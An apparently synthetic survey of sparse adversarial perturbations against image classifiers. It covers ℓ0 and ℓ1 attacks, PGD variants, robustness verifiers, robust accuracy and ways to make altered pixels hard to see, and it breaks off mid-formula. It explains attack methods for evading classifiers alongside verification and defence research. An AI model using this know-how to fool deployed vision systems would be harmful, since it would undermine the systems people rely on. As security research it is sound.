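# Sparse, nearly imperceptible adversarial perturbations and global optimisation methods for finding them

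## Perturbations, norms and robustness guarantees

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a machine-learning model's input, chosen so that the model gives a wrong answer even though a person would still give the right one. Most research concerns image classifiers, programs that identify what a picture shows. A perturbation is sparse if it alters only a few pixels, and dense if it alters most or all of them, usually by a small amount each. Finding the smallest perturbation that causes a wrong answer is an optimisation problem. Researchers approach it by following gradients, by heuristic search, or by exact search, which ends with a proof that no smaller perturbation exists.

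*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the field to two groups. Biggio and colleagues, starting from a security question, showed that an attacker could evade a trained classifier by altering its input. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and called the altered input an adversarial example. The sparse branch began with *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the saliency-map attack. This attack uses the network's derivatives to choose which pixels to change. On handwritten digits, it produced the attacker's chosen wrong label 97.10% of the time while altering 4.02% of the input on average, or about 32 of 784 pixels. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) changed only one pixel, chosen by evolutionary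 search.

Some papers justify studying sparse attacks separately with physical examples. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, imagine sunlit raindrops on a stop sign, and Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, mention failed pixels, stickers and dirt on a windshield. These are illustrations more than measurements, and a sticker fits the model loosely because it covers one connected patch, while a sparse attacker may scatter the pixels anywhere. A better reason is that robustness to one kind of change need not carry over to another. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) points out that a network vulnerable to the usual attacks may resist the one-pixel attack, and vice versa. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, expect sparse attacks to expose weaknesses that dense ones leave untested. Separate testing does not always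 reveal a weakness. *USAD* (2026), which presents a statistical detector for adversarial images, tests sparse attacks separately because they distort images differently, and its detector caught them at close to its full power.

### The classifier and its margin

A greyscale image is a list of numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), one for each pixel. Each handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard test set, has 28 × 28 pixels and therefore 784 numbers. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Each image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels and therefore 3,072 numbers.

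A classifier is a function *f* that takes such a list *x* and returns one score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Many networks finish by converting the scores into probabilities, but the conversion keeps their order, so the scores are enough. If *y* is the correct class, the margin is

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x),$$

the score of the correct class minus the highest rival score. Suppose a picture of a 7 scores 5.2 for "7", 4.0 for "1" and less for everything else. The margin is 1.2, and the attacker has to close that gap. At zero the two classes tie, and it is convenient to count the tie as a success for the attacker. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a recent work on sparse attacks, asks for a margin strictly below zero, which makes a difference only on exact ties.

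Verifiers, the programs that try to prove robustness, often define it relative to the class the network originally predicted, rather than the correct class, as *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) does. The two conventions differ only on images the network misclassifies, where an attacker who only wants an error doesn't need to change the image.

An adversarial example is an image *x* + δ that lies close to *x* under some stated measure and has a margin of zero or less. It must also be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. This condition matters when the perturbation is sparse, because each altered pixel has to change a lot. Modas and colleagues attacked a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without enforcing the valid range. The attack fooled the network almost every time while changing 0.037% of the pixels on average, but its success rate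 fell to 13% once they clipped the pixels back into range.

Image files also restrict each value to one of 256 levels. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, search over continuous values, round the result, and then adjust one pixel value at a time to restore any attack quality lost in rounding.

### Measuring a change

The vector δ = (0.6, 0, −0.3, 0, 0.2) describes changes to the pixels of a five-pixel greyscale image. Four measures of the vector's size are common in the literature.

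| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 count | number of entries that are not zero | 3 |
| ℓ1 norm | 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 | 1.1 |
| ℓ2 norm | √(0.36 + 0.09 + 0.04) | 0.7 |
| ℓ∞ norm | largest absolute entry | 0.6 |

The ℓ0 count is not strictly a norm, because doubling δ doubles the other three values but leaves the count at 3. The count does not depend on how much each pixel changes, so a sparse attacker usually changes the chosen pixels by a large amount.

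Which of two perturbations is smaller depends on the measure. Turning one black pixel white has size 1 under ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Shifting every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1 has an ℓ0 count of 784, an ℓ1 norm of 78.4 and an ℓ2 norm of 2.8, but an ℓ∞ norm of only 0.1. The single-pixel change is therefore smaller under the first three measures but ten times larger under ℓ∞. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which measure is best and remark that none captures human perception perfectly.

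Published numbers for colour images are easy to misread because some count altered pixels (the pixel-wise count) and others count altered colour values (the entry-wise count). Changing red, green and blue in three pixels alters three pixels but nine entries. Croce and Hein use the pixel-wise count, in which a pixel counts once if any of its channels differs. In the saliency-map attack, every channel counts separately. Carlini and Wagner do not find this threat model meaningful, but they evaluate under both models when comparing their attack with the saliency-map attack. Cinà and colleagues also let attacks change each value independently, so a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values that can be changed.

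The number of altered entries only partly determines the number of altered pixels. Nine altered entries may lie in as few as three pixels or as many as nine. A proof that no change to *k* pixels fools the network also covers every change to *k* entries, since *k* entries lie in at most *k* pixels. However, a proof for *k* entries does not cover every change to *k* pixels, because changing *k* pixels can alter up to 3*k* entries.

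### The smallest perturbation, or any within a budget

The search problem comes in two forms. In the first, the attacker looks for the minimum perturbation:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_0 \quad \text{such that} \quad m(x+\delta) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ 0 \le x+\delta \le 1.$$

The second form of the problem is to decide whether any valid change to at most *k* pixels, where *k* is a fixed budget, brings the margin to zero or below. Attacks on this form usually try to minimise the margin within the budget and then check its sign.

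A method that answers the second question reliably also solves the first. If no change to *k* pixels works, no change to fewer pixels works either, so the minimum is the smallest budget for which the answer is yes. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) note in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that binary search will find it. Ten questions suffice for a 784-pixel image, though even one may take a lot of computation. Conversely, a single run of an attack that looks for the minimum gives a success rate for every budget *k*, which is the share of images on which the attack needed *k* pixels or fewer.

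Both forms are hard for two reasons specific to the ℓ0 count. First, the set of allowed images is not convex. If two images each differ from the original in one pixel, a different pixel in each case, both respect a budget of one, but their average differs from the original in two pixels and exceeds it. Standard optimisation methods rely on convexity for their guarantees. Second, there are many ways to choose the pixels. For an MNIST digit, Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024) report 1.6 × 10¹⁰ sets of four pixels, 2.4 × 10¹² of five and 3.2 × 10¹⁴ of six in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*. Each set also allows a continuous range of values.

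### Targets and access

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as making the network read a 7 as a 1. The minimum untargeted perturbation is therefore never larger than the minimum for any single target. Running a targeted attack once for each wrong class and keeping the best result gives an untargeted attack. Su and colleagues computed their untargeted success rates on CIFAR-10 this way, with nine targeted attempts per image. Carlini and Wagner report targeted results for a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class and the hardest, and these results can differ considerably on the same network. A robustness proof normally concerns the untargeted case, so it must rule out every wrong class.

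Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), describes a white-box attacker as having full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker as knowing little or nothing about it but being able to submit inputs and see outputs, and grey-box attackers as falling somewhere between. For the attacks discussed here, white-box access mainly means access to the network's architecture and trained weights, from which the attacker can compute gradients. Black-box attacks also differ in whether a query returns the scores of all classes or only the predicted label. The one-pixel attack needs the class probabilities but no gradients.

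Researchers grant the attacker white-box access because they want to know the worst case, and because secrecy protects a network less than one might hope. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attacker limited to queries can train a substitute network, attack it, and transfer the resulting adversarial examples to the original. Exact search also needs the weights, because it writes the network as a system of constraints, but this is no great obstacle for someone who owns the network.

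### What an attack shows and what a proof shows

An adversarial example gives an upper bound on the minimum perturbation that changes a classifier's prediction, and a certificate gives a lower bound. If an attack on an image succeeds by changing 12 pixels, the minimum is at most 12, which anyone can confirm by running the classifier once on the altered image. If a verifier also produces a certificate for a budget of 5, a proof that no change to 5 or fewer pixels alters the prediction, the minimum is at least 6. Extending the certificate to a budget of 11 would prove that the minimum is exactly 12.

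An attack with a budget of 8 pixels can fail because no adversarial 8-pixel perturbation exists or because the search missed one, so its failure does not prove that the model is robust to such perturbations.

Defensive distillation, which trains one network on the softened outputs of another, cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner later built three stronger attacks, one of them sparse, and each succeeded on 100% of the images, which showed that the 0.5% rate was due to the weakness of the earlier attacks.

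Failed sparse attacks can also make a network look more robust than it is. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares two attacks on networks whose training included sparse adversarial examples. The gradient-based attack used in that training failed on 75–84% of the images, while a random search that uses no gradients failed on only 35–61%. Testing with the gradient-based attack alone would therefore have greatly overestimated the networks' robustness. Even the 35–61% is only an upper bound on the share of images that are safe.

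### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a vulnerable image. It is complete if, given enough time, it either certifies each image or finds an adversarial example for it.

Verification that is sound but not complete takes comparatively little computation. The verifier replaces the exact problem with a relaxation, an easier problem that admits every solution of the original and possibly some that the original rules out. Solving the relaxation gives a lower bound on the true margin everywhere within the budget. If the bound is positive, the image is safe. If it is zero or negative, the verifier cannot tell whether the image is vulnerable or the bound is too loose. A valid bound therefore rules out false certificates but may leave robust images uncertified (Maleki and Adibi, 2026, *Cascading Robustness Verification*).

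Completeness requires far more computation. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that complete verification is NP-complete for ordinary networks built from ReLU units, which return max(0, *a*); no known method is fast on every such problem. Tjeng and colleagues note that under a time limit, a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one and leaves some images undecided, although more time will let it decide more of them. Verifiers for few-pixel attacks often combine the two kinds, using a fast incomplete method for most cases and a slow complete one for the rest.

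These guarantees have conditions. Deng and colleagues call the soundness of their verifier "relative" because it depends on the soundness of the optimisation software that settles the last cases. An implementation may also fail to provide the guarantee proved mathematically. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed that earlier implementations of one family of certifiers were unsound in ways an attacker could exploit, partly because they relied on a numerical approximation that does not guarantee a valid bound. Finally, a certificate guarantees only that the network's answer is stable, so, as Brau and colleagues stress, an answer that is confidently wrong can still have a valid certificate.

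### Robust accuracy

A certificate or an adversarial example concerns a single image. Robust accuracy summarises robustness over a test set as the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, including no perturbation at all. It equals ordinary accuracy when the budget is zero and cannot rise as the budget grows.

The share of images that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and the share that stays correctly classified under every attack tried is an upper bound. Maleki and Adibi give an example with dense perturbations of MNIST digits, where the upper bound was 48%. A verifier based on one computationally demanding relaxation certified 22% of the images, and adding a less demanding verifier raised the figure to 36%, which left 12% undecided. A complete verifier can close the gap between the bounds. For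 one MNIST network and changes of at most 0.1 per pixel, Tjeng and colleagues found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and certified all the others, so the robust accuracy was exactly 95.62%.

Attack papers tend to report success rates instead, and the denominator varies. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. If a network has 90% ordinary accuracy and an attack succeeds on half of the images the network classifies correctly, robust accuracy is at most 45%, not the 50% obtained by subtracting the success rate from 100%.

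## How dense gradient attacks differ from sparse ones

The usual way to attack an image classifier is projected gradient descent (PGD), which shifts every pixel slightly, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued for it as the reference attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls it the standard benchmark. PGD works badly when the attacker may change only a few pixels. A classifier with six input pixels is small enough to show why by hand.

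### Gradient, step and projection

PGD looks for an adversarial example among the valid images within some radius ε of the original. In each round the attacker computes the gradient *g* of the margin at the current image, where the entry *g*ᵢ is the rate at which the margin rises as pixel *i* gets brighter. The attacker then takes a step of length η in the direction that lowers the margin fastest. Finally comes the projection, which replaces the result with the nearest image that lies within the radius and has every value between 0 and 1. Under ℓ∞ the whole round is

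$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(t)} - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big),$$

where sign(*g*) keeps only the sign of each entry and Π is the projection, which in this case just clips each pixel separately. Mądry and colleagues write a plus sign, because they raise the network's training loss instead of lowering the margin.

Which direction is fastest depends on how one measures the length of a step. The attacker minimises *g*·δ, the predicted change in the margin, over all steps δ of size at most η. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, list the solutions for three norms:

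$$\delta_\infty = -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \delta_2 = -\eta\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \delta_1 = -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_j)\,e_j.$$

In the last formula, *j* is the entry with the largest absolute gradient, and *e*ⱼ is 1 at that entry and 0 elsewhere. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 steps change every pixel with a nonzero gradient, while the ℓ1 step changes only one.

The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change to any pixel, so once one pixel has moved by η, moving all the others by η does not increase the perturbation's size. Under ℓ2, moving a pixel by *t* adds *t*² to the squared size but lowers the margin in proportion to *t*, so a small enough move of any pixel is worth making. Under ℓ1, the size and the reduction in margin both grow in proportion to *t*, so the whole step goes to the pixel that lowers the margin most per unit of change.

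A network's gradient varies from image to image, so PGD could in principle get stuck. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. The team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from ℓ∞ balls, which are convex and allow every pixel to change.

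### Six pixels

Let the margin be *m*(*x*) = *w*·*x* − 0.19, with

$$w = (2,\ -1.5,\ 1,\ 0.8,\ -0.5,\ 0.2), \qquad x = (0.5,\ 0.4,\ 0.9,\ 0.3,\ 0.5,\ 0.5).$$

Then *w*·*x* = 1.39 and the margin is 1.2. The gradient is *w* at every image, so PGD needs only one step of the right length. Ignoring the pixel limits of 0 and 1, the smallest successful change is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights under ℓ∞ (1.2 / 6 = 0.2), by the Euclidean length of the weights under ℓ2 (1.2 / 2.86 ≈ 0.42), and by the largest absolute weight under ℓ1 (1.2 / 2 = 0.6).

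| Measure minimised | A smallest perturbation | Size | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2) | 0.2 | 6 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.29, 0.22, −0.15, −0.12, 0.07, −0.03) | 0.42 | 6 |
| ℓ1, ignoring the limits | (−0.6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 1 |
| ℓ1, within the limits | (−0.5, 0.133, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.633 | 2 |
| ℓ0 | (−0.5, 0.6, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 solutions stay between 0 and 1. The unrestricted ℓ1 solution does not, since it takes the first pixel to −0.1.

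For the ℓ0 count, the attacker may push each chosen pixel to 0 or 1. Pixel 1 can fall by 0.5 and has weight 2, so it can lower the margin by 1.0. The largest possible decreases for the six pixels, in order, are 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.1. Changing one pixel lowers the margin by at most 1.0, which is too little, but changing two can lower it by up to 1.9, so the minimum is two. Five of the fifteen possible pairs are enough.

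Spreading the change helps a dense attacker more as the image grows. For a linear classifier on the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, with an average absolute weight of 1, moving every value by 0.0004, a tenth of one level in an ordinary image file, is enough to remove a margin of 1.2. A larger image only gives a sparse attacker more pixels to choose from, because each colour value it changes can reduce the margin by at most the value's absolute weight times the distance it has left to move.

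### Why the recipe fails for a pixel count

Running PGD with a budget of *k* pixels requires a projection and a direction. The projection is easy, since it keeps the *k* largest changes and undoes the rest. The direction is difficult because the number of changed pixels stays constant when an already changed pixel changes further, and jumps by one when a new pixel starts to change. The gradient of this number is therefore zero or undefined, so it cannot be used to choose which pixels to swap.

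Suppose the attacker can change at most two pixels of the six-pixel image and takes ℓ∞ steps of 0.1. After the first step all six changes are equally large, so the projection keeps an arbitrary two. If it keeps pixels 4 and 6, these have changed by 0.2 after the next step and the other four by 0.1, so the projection keeps pixels 4 and 6 again, as it does in every later round. Together they can lower the margin by at most 0.34, so the attack fails. Steps proportional to the gradient would start with pixels 1 and 2 and succeed here, but they fix the choice of pixels just as early.

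Within a convex ball, PGD can gradually shift the perturbation from some pixels to others, but the set allowed by a pixel budget is not convex. Once the budget is full, the attacker has to restore pixel 4 to its original value before changing pixel 1, and restoring it raises the margin. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) found that PGD with this projection tends to get trapped in local optima. With a budget of 20 pixels, it left 21–29% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly classified by four networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. A combination of stronger sparse attacks left only 5–7%. Some of those attacks still use gradients, but they choose the pixels separately from their values.

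One could instead try every set of pixels. A 28 × 28 image has this many sets of exactly *k* pixels:

| *k* | Sets of pixels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 784 |
| 2 | 306,936 |
| 3 | 80,007,984 |
| 4 | about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 5 | about 2.4 × 10¹² |

Smaller sets need no separate check, because a pixel in the set may keep its original value. Even so, at *k* = 5, a computer that checked a million sets per second would need four weeks for one digit, and checking each set requires a search over five continuous pixel values.

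### When sorting the pixels is enough

For a linear classifier, this search is unnecessary. The largest decrease each pixel can produce doesn't depend on the other pixels, and the decreases add up. No set of *k* pixels can therefore produce a larger total decrease than the top *k* in the sorted list, so sorting gives a provable minimum. The order must account for how far each pixel can change as well as its gradient. Pixel 4 has a larger weight than pixel 5 (0.8 against 0.5) but ranks lower because it is already close to black.

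The argument can fail for a network in two ways. First, the gradient describes the effect of small changes, but a sparse attacker makes large ones. If the term 2*x*₁ in the example is replaced with 2 max(*x*₁, 0.4), which a single ReLU can produce, the margin and gradient at *x*₁ = 0.5 stay the same, so pixel 1 still ranks first with a predicted decrease of 1.0. But the true decrease is only 0.2, because the term stops falling at 0.4. Changing pixel 1 and either pixel 2 or pixel 3 now lowers the margin by 1.1, which isn't enough, while changing pixels 2 and 3 together lowers it by 1.8. Second, pixels can interact. If changing pixel 2 already switches off a ReLU that pixel 3 also feeds, changing pixel 3 may add nothing.

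*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measures how serious this is. If a pixel with *C* colour channels changes by *v*, the error of the gradient's prediction satisfies

$$|\Delta m - g_i \cdot v| \le \lambda_i C/2,$$

where λᵢ limits how quickly the gradient can change as that pixel moves. Dense PGD keeps its errors small by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient, but one full pixel change is a large step however few pixels the attacker uses. At images partway through a sparse attack, the correlation between predicted and true margin changes was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks. On five ImageNet networks it ranged from −0.21 to 0.04. For two robust ImageNet networks, the 0.1% of pixels with the best predictions would on average have raised the margin slightly.

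Interactions between pixels seem to matter less, at least for small moves. When the search exchanged one pixel for another, the combined effect correlated almost perfectly (0.95 to 1.00) with the sum of the two separate effects. The main difficulty is predicting the effect of changing a single pixel.

The same paper tests GreedyPixel, which comes close to plain sorting because it orders the pixels by their gradients at the original image and never revises the order. When attacks could change 20 pixels, the nine CIFAR-10 networks still classified 48–69% of the images correctly under GreedyPixel, compared with 5–14% under the standard combination of sparse attacks.

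### The ℓ1 norm as a substitute for counting

The number of changed entries has no useful gradient, so many attacks limit or minimise the ℓ1 norm instead. Minimising the count is NP-hard, and Modas and colleagues describe using the ℓ1 norm as the most common way to avoid it. The ℓ1 ball is convex, and each of its corners is a perturbation that changes a single entry. A linear function reaches its minimum over the ball at a corner, which is why ℓ1 solutions tend to be sparse.

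The ℓ1 norm is also a lower bound on the entry-wise ℓ0 count, because no valid change to one colour value exceeds 1. So if an image has no adversarial example within ℓ1 radius *k*, it has none with *k* changed entries. The ℓ1 ball is therefore a relaxation of the ℓ0 ball, though it is looser than the convex hull that some verifiers use.

A perturbation with a small ℓ1 norm is not necessarily sparse. Robustness tests on CIFAR-10 commonly use an ℓ1 radius of 12, which allows an attack to change 12 colour values from 0 to 1, or all 3,072 values by 0.0039 each, about one level in an 8-bit image. For this reason, Zhong and Liu argue that attacks should control the number of changed values directly.

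The limits on pixel values weaken the ℓ1 substitute further. In the example, the unrestricted ℓ1 solution needs pixel 1 to fall by 0.6, but it can fall by only 0.5. Clipping leaves a margin of 0.2, so the attack fails. Clipping also cut the success rate of an ℓ1 attack to 13% in tests by Modas and colleagues. Their own attack, SparseFool, fixes a pixel at its limit once it gets there, then changes the pixel with the next largest gradient. In the example, it changes pixel 1 by 0.5 and pixel 2 by 0.133, for a total of 0.633.

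Croce and Hein prove that the steepest ℓ1 step within the pixel limits always moves entries to their limits, starting with the largest absolute gradient, until the total change reaches the radius. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an entry can move by half a unit on average, so a step of radius ε changes somewhat more than 2ε entries. At radius 12 that is more than 24 entries, whereas the steepest step without the pixel limits changes only one.

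Filling entries in order of gradient can also select too many pixels. Suppose pixel 1 in the example starts at 0.05 instead of 0.5, and the constant changes to keep the margin at 1.2. The ℓ1 attacker still begins with pixel 1, because it has the largest weight, but gains only 0.1 from it. Pixel 2 then contributes 0.9 and pixel 3 the remaining 0.2, for a total ℓ1 change of 0.85. Changing only pixels 2 and 3 would also close the margin, with a total change of 0.9, so minimising ℓ1 selects three pixels when two are enough.

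### ℓ1-APGD

Earlier versions of PGD for ℓ1 projected onto the ball and then clipped the result to valid pixel values. Croce and Hein show that this leaves part of the radius unused. Suppose the radius is 0.7 and a step on the original six-pixel image would change pixel 1 by −1.0 and pixel 2 by 0.5. Projecting onto the ball reduces these changes to −0.6 and 0.1, and clipping then gives −0.5 and 0.1. These changes total only 0.6, and the margin is still 0.05. The nearest image that satisfies both constraints has changes of −0.5 and 0.2, which use the whole radius and bring the margin to −0.1. Computing this exact projection takes about as long as projecting onto the ball alone.

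ℓ1-APGD uses the exact projection and varies how many entries each step changes. Strictly steepest steps would be too slow because they change only about 2ε of the 3,072 entries at a time. The attack starts by changing a fifth of all entries per step. At regular checkpoints, it resets this number to two thirds of the number of entries changed in the best perturbation so far, so the steps become sparser as the search proceeds. It also spends the first 30% of its steps in a ball with three times the target radius and the next 30% in one with twice the target radius, which gives the final phase a better starting point.

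Researchers still use ℓ1-APGD, which dates from 2021, as a standard ℓ1 attack. With 100 steps on a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ2 attacks, it left 30.2% of images correctly classified at radius 12, compared with 35.1% for SLIDE, an earlier ℓ1 version of PGD. Two studies from 2026 examine how sparse ℓ1-APGD's perturbations are.

### How concentrated ℓ1 attacks are

In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the ℓ1 radius fixed and capped how much each colour value could change. They tightened the cap in steps from 64/255 to 2/255 and looked for the tightest cap that preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success. They tested three attacks (ℓ1-APGD, SLIDE and one that minimises the norm) on six ordinary networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, for a total of 18 settings.

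In all 18, a cap of 32/255 or less was enough. At the selected caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the largest single change fell by about 80%. Effective support, the squared ℓ1 norm divided by the squared ℓ2 norm, nearly tripled. This measure equals *n* when *n* entries change equally, and is about 1.5 for the perturbation (−0.5, 0.133). For ℓ1-APGD on an ImageNet network, capped perturbations had a median effective support of about 1,770 colour values, compared with 215 for uncapped ones of the same ℓ1 size.

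The attack has to enforce the cap during the search. On CIFAR-10, clipping one attack's finished perturbations to 16/255 left it with 4% success, while optimising under the same cap gave 92%. An uncapped search can also miss many adversarial examples. On an ImageNet transformer, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255, even though every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap.

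For ordinary networks, success within an ℓ1 radius is poor evidence of vulnerability to few-pixel changes, since a much more even perturbation usually works as well. On two of the networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, however, ℓ1-APGD could not keep 95% of its success under any cap tested. A plausible reason is that this training made them resistant to small, widespread changes, so large ones worked better.

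Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tested attacks using ℓp norms with *p* from 1 to 2 on nine architectures and four image sets. The ℓp norm is the *p*-th root of the sum of the absolute changes, each raised to the power *p*. For each test, they chose the radius so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal level. They used two sparsity measures, one of them the Gini index that economists use for inequality. Both measure how unevenly the change is distributed and give little weight to tiny changes.

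Sparsity generally fell as *p* rose, but peaked near *p* = 1.3, and values between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between sparse and smooth perturbations. This is plausible because, without pixel limits, the steepest step for *p* above 1 moves each entry in proportion to |*g*ᵢ| raised to the power 1/(*p* − 1). At *p* = 1.3 in the six-pixel example, every pixel moves, but the first two account for about 90% of the total change.

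The peak partly reflects a change of algorithm. Duhme and colleagues used ℓ1-APGD at *p* = 1 and a different method for larger values. Measured by the number of non-zero entries, ℓ1-APGD's perturbations were less sparse on most networks than those the other method produced at *p* = 1.01. The norm and the search procedure both affect sparsity, and this experiment cannot fully separate their effects.

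### Whether robustness to dense attacks carries over

Adversarial training, the main defence against these attacks, generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. The perturbations in these examples are usually bounded in a single norm, and for CIFAR-10 the usual radius is 8/255 under ℓ∞ or 0.5 under ℓ2. Changing a single pixel from black to white exceeds both radii, so it can fall outside the perturbations the network was trained on.

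A classifier can even be more robust than another to ℓ∞ attacks but less robust to sparse ones. For example, a classifier might rely on pixel 1 alone, with weight 4 and the same margin of 1.2 as the six-pixel classifier. An ℓ∞ attacker would then need a change of 0.3 instead of 0.2, but a sparse attacker would need to change only one pixel instead of two.

Zhong and Liu tested how much robustness carries over in CIFAR-10 networks, using a combination of sparse attacks that could change 20 pixels.

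| Training | Networks | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, *k* = 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ∞ attacks | 4 | 84.6–92.4% | 5.3–6.7% |
| Against ℓ2 attacks | 4 | 89.8–95.2% | 4.9–14.1% |
| Against ℓ1 attacks | 2 | 76.2–80.7% | 16.8–16.9% |
| Against their own sparse attack | 2 | 84.5–89.8% | 36.2–61.7% |

Dense training helps a little, ℓ1 training somewhat more, and sparse training most, provided the sparse attack used in training is a good one. Two networks trained with the simple projected version of PGD kept only 2.4% and 4.5%, less than any of the densely trained networks.

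*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* has since lowered these figures by adding a stronger attack to the combination. In its tests, five ℓ∞-trained networks kept 2.6–7.4% accuracy and four ℓ2-trained networks kept 3.9–11.1%. An ordinary network kept 5.0% when the attacker could change 5 pixels and 0.1% when the attacker could change 10. Training against dense attacks made the attacker use roughly four times as many pixels for the same effect.

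On ImageNet even that benefit is uncertain. Against attacks on 20 of 50,176 pixels, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 15.0% robust accuracy, and two ℓ∞-trained networks with the same architecture kept 16.9% and 14.8%. These percentages also count errors made before any attack, which are usually more common after adversarial training. An ℓ∞-trained transformer kept 42.9%, but without an ordinary version for comparison, its higher accuracy could be due to the training or the architecture.

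Under ℓ1 attacks, the gap between the two kinds of dense training is wider. Croce and Hein tested two networks from the same research group at radius 12. The one trained against ℓ2 attacks kept 26.9% robust accuracy, compared with 4.9% for the one trained against ℓ∞ attacks. This may be partly because an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 allows one colour value to change by 0.5, whereas the ℓ∞ ball allows only 0.03. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports the same weakness in four representative networks, with ℓ1 attacks consistently the most damaging to those trained under ℓ∞. Across ten networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, robustness under the worst of several norms averaged 23.5 percentage points lower than robustness under ℓ∞ alone.

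Such rankings can therefore be misleading about sparse robustness. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that existing benchmarks do not cover sparse robustness, and they assembled a set of attacks to evaluate 30 robust models under ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

Duhme and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is particularly effective against sparse attacks, but their training drew *p* at random between 1 and 2, so the networks had already seen concentrated perturbations. After this training, attacks with *p* near 1 had to alter most of the image on some networks. The result supports training against several norms, but it doesn't show how much training against dense attacks alone would have helped.

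## What makes a few changed pixels hard to see

A pixel budget encourages large changes, which tend to appear as scattered bright, dark or oddly coloured dots. In a photograph shown by Croce and Hein, the dots are plain to see even though the attack changed only 0.04% of the pixels. When they also limited how much each pixel could change, their attacks changed 2.7% of the pixels. The dots remained visible under one kind of limit and nearly vanished under another.

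### A uniform cap

The simplest limit is to cap the change in every pixel at the same amount. Without this cap, changing two pixels was enough to remove the six-pixel classifier's margin of 1.2. If no pixel may change by more than 0.25, the largest decreases in margin that pixels 1 to 6 can produce are 0.5, 0.375, 0.25, 0.2, 0.125 and 0.05. The three largest add up to 1.125, which is less than the margin, and the four largest add up to 1.325, so at least four pixels must now change.

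| Amplitude cap | Minimum number of pixels |
|---|---|
| 0.343 or more | 2 |
| 0.267 to 0.342 | 3 |
| 0.227 to 0.266 | 4 |
| 0.207 to 0.226 | 5 |
| 0.200 to 0.206 | 6 |
| below 0.200 | no attack exists |

A cap of 0.2 per pixel leaves only the dense ℓ∞ solution, which changes all six pixels by 0.2. A minimum pixel count therefore means little unless the cap is also stated. A certificate of robustness to uncapped changes in *k* pixels also covers capped changes in *k* pixels, but not the other way round.

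Modas and colleagues proposed hiding sparse changes with a uniform cap on how much each pixel can change. Croce and Hein tried caps of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet and could still see some of the changes. Some altered pixels didn't match the colour of their neighbours, and others sat on a plain background. Almost any variation shows in a clear sky, so a uniform cap has to be very small to hide changes there, which makes it needlessly strict in grass or gravel.

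### A cap that follows the image

Croce and Hein's alternative gives each pixel its own cap, computed from the pixel and its four direct neighbours. For a greyscale image, let *s*ᵢ(row) be the standard deviation of pixel *i* and its left and right neighbours, and *s*ᵢ(col) the same for the neighbours above and below. Then

$$\sigma_i = \sqrt{\min\{s_i^{\text{row}},\, s_i^{\text{col}}\}}, \qquad |\delta_i| \le \kappa\,\sigma_i,$$

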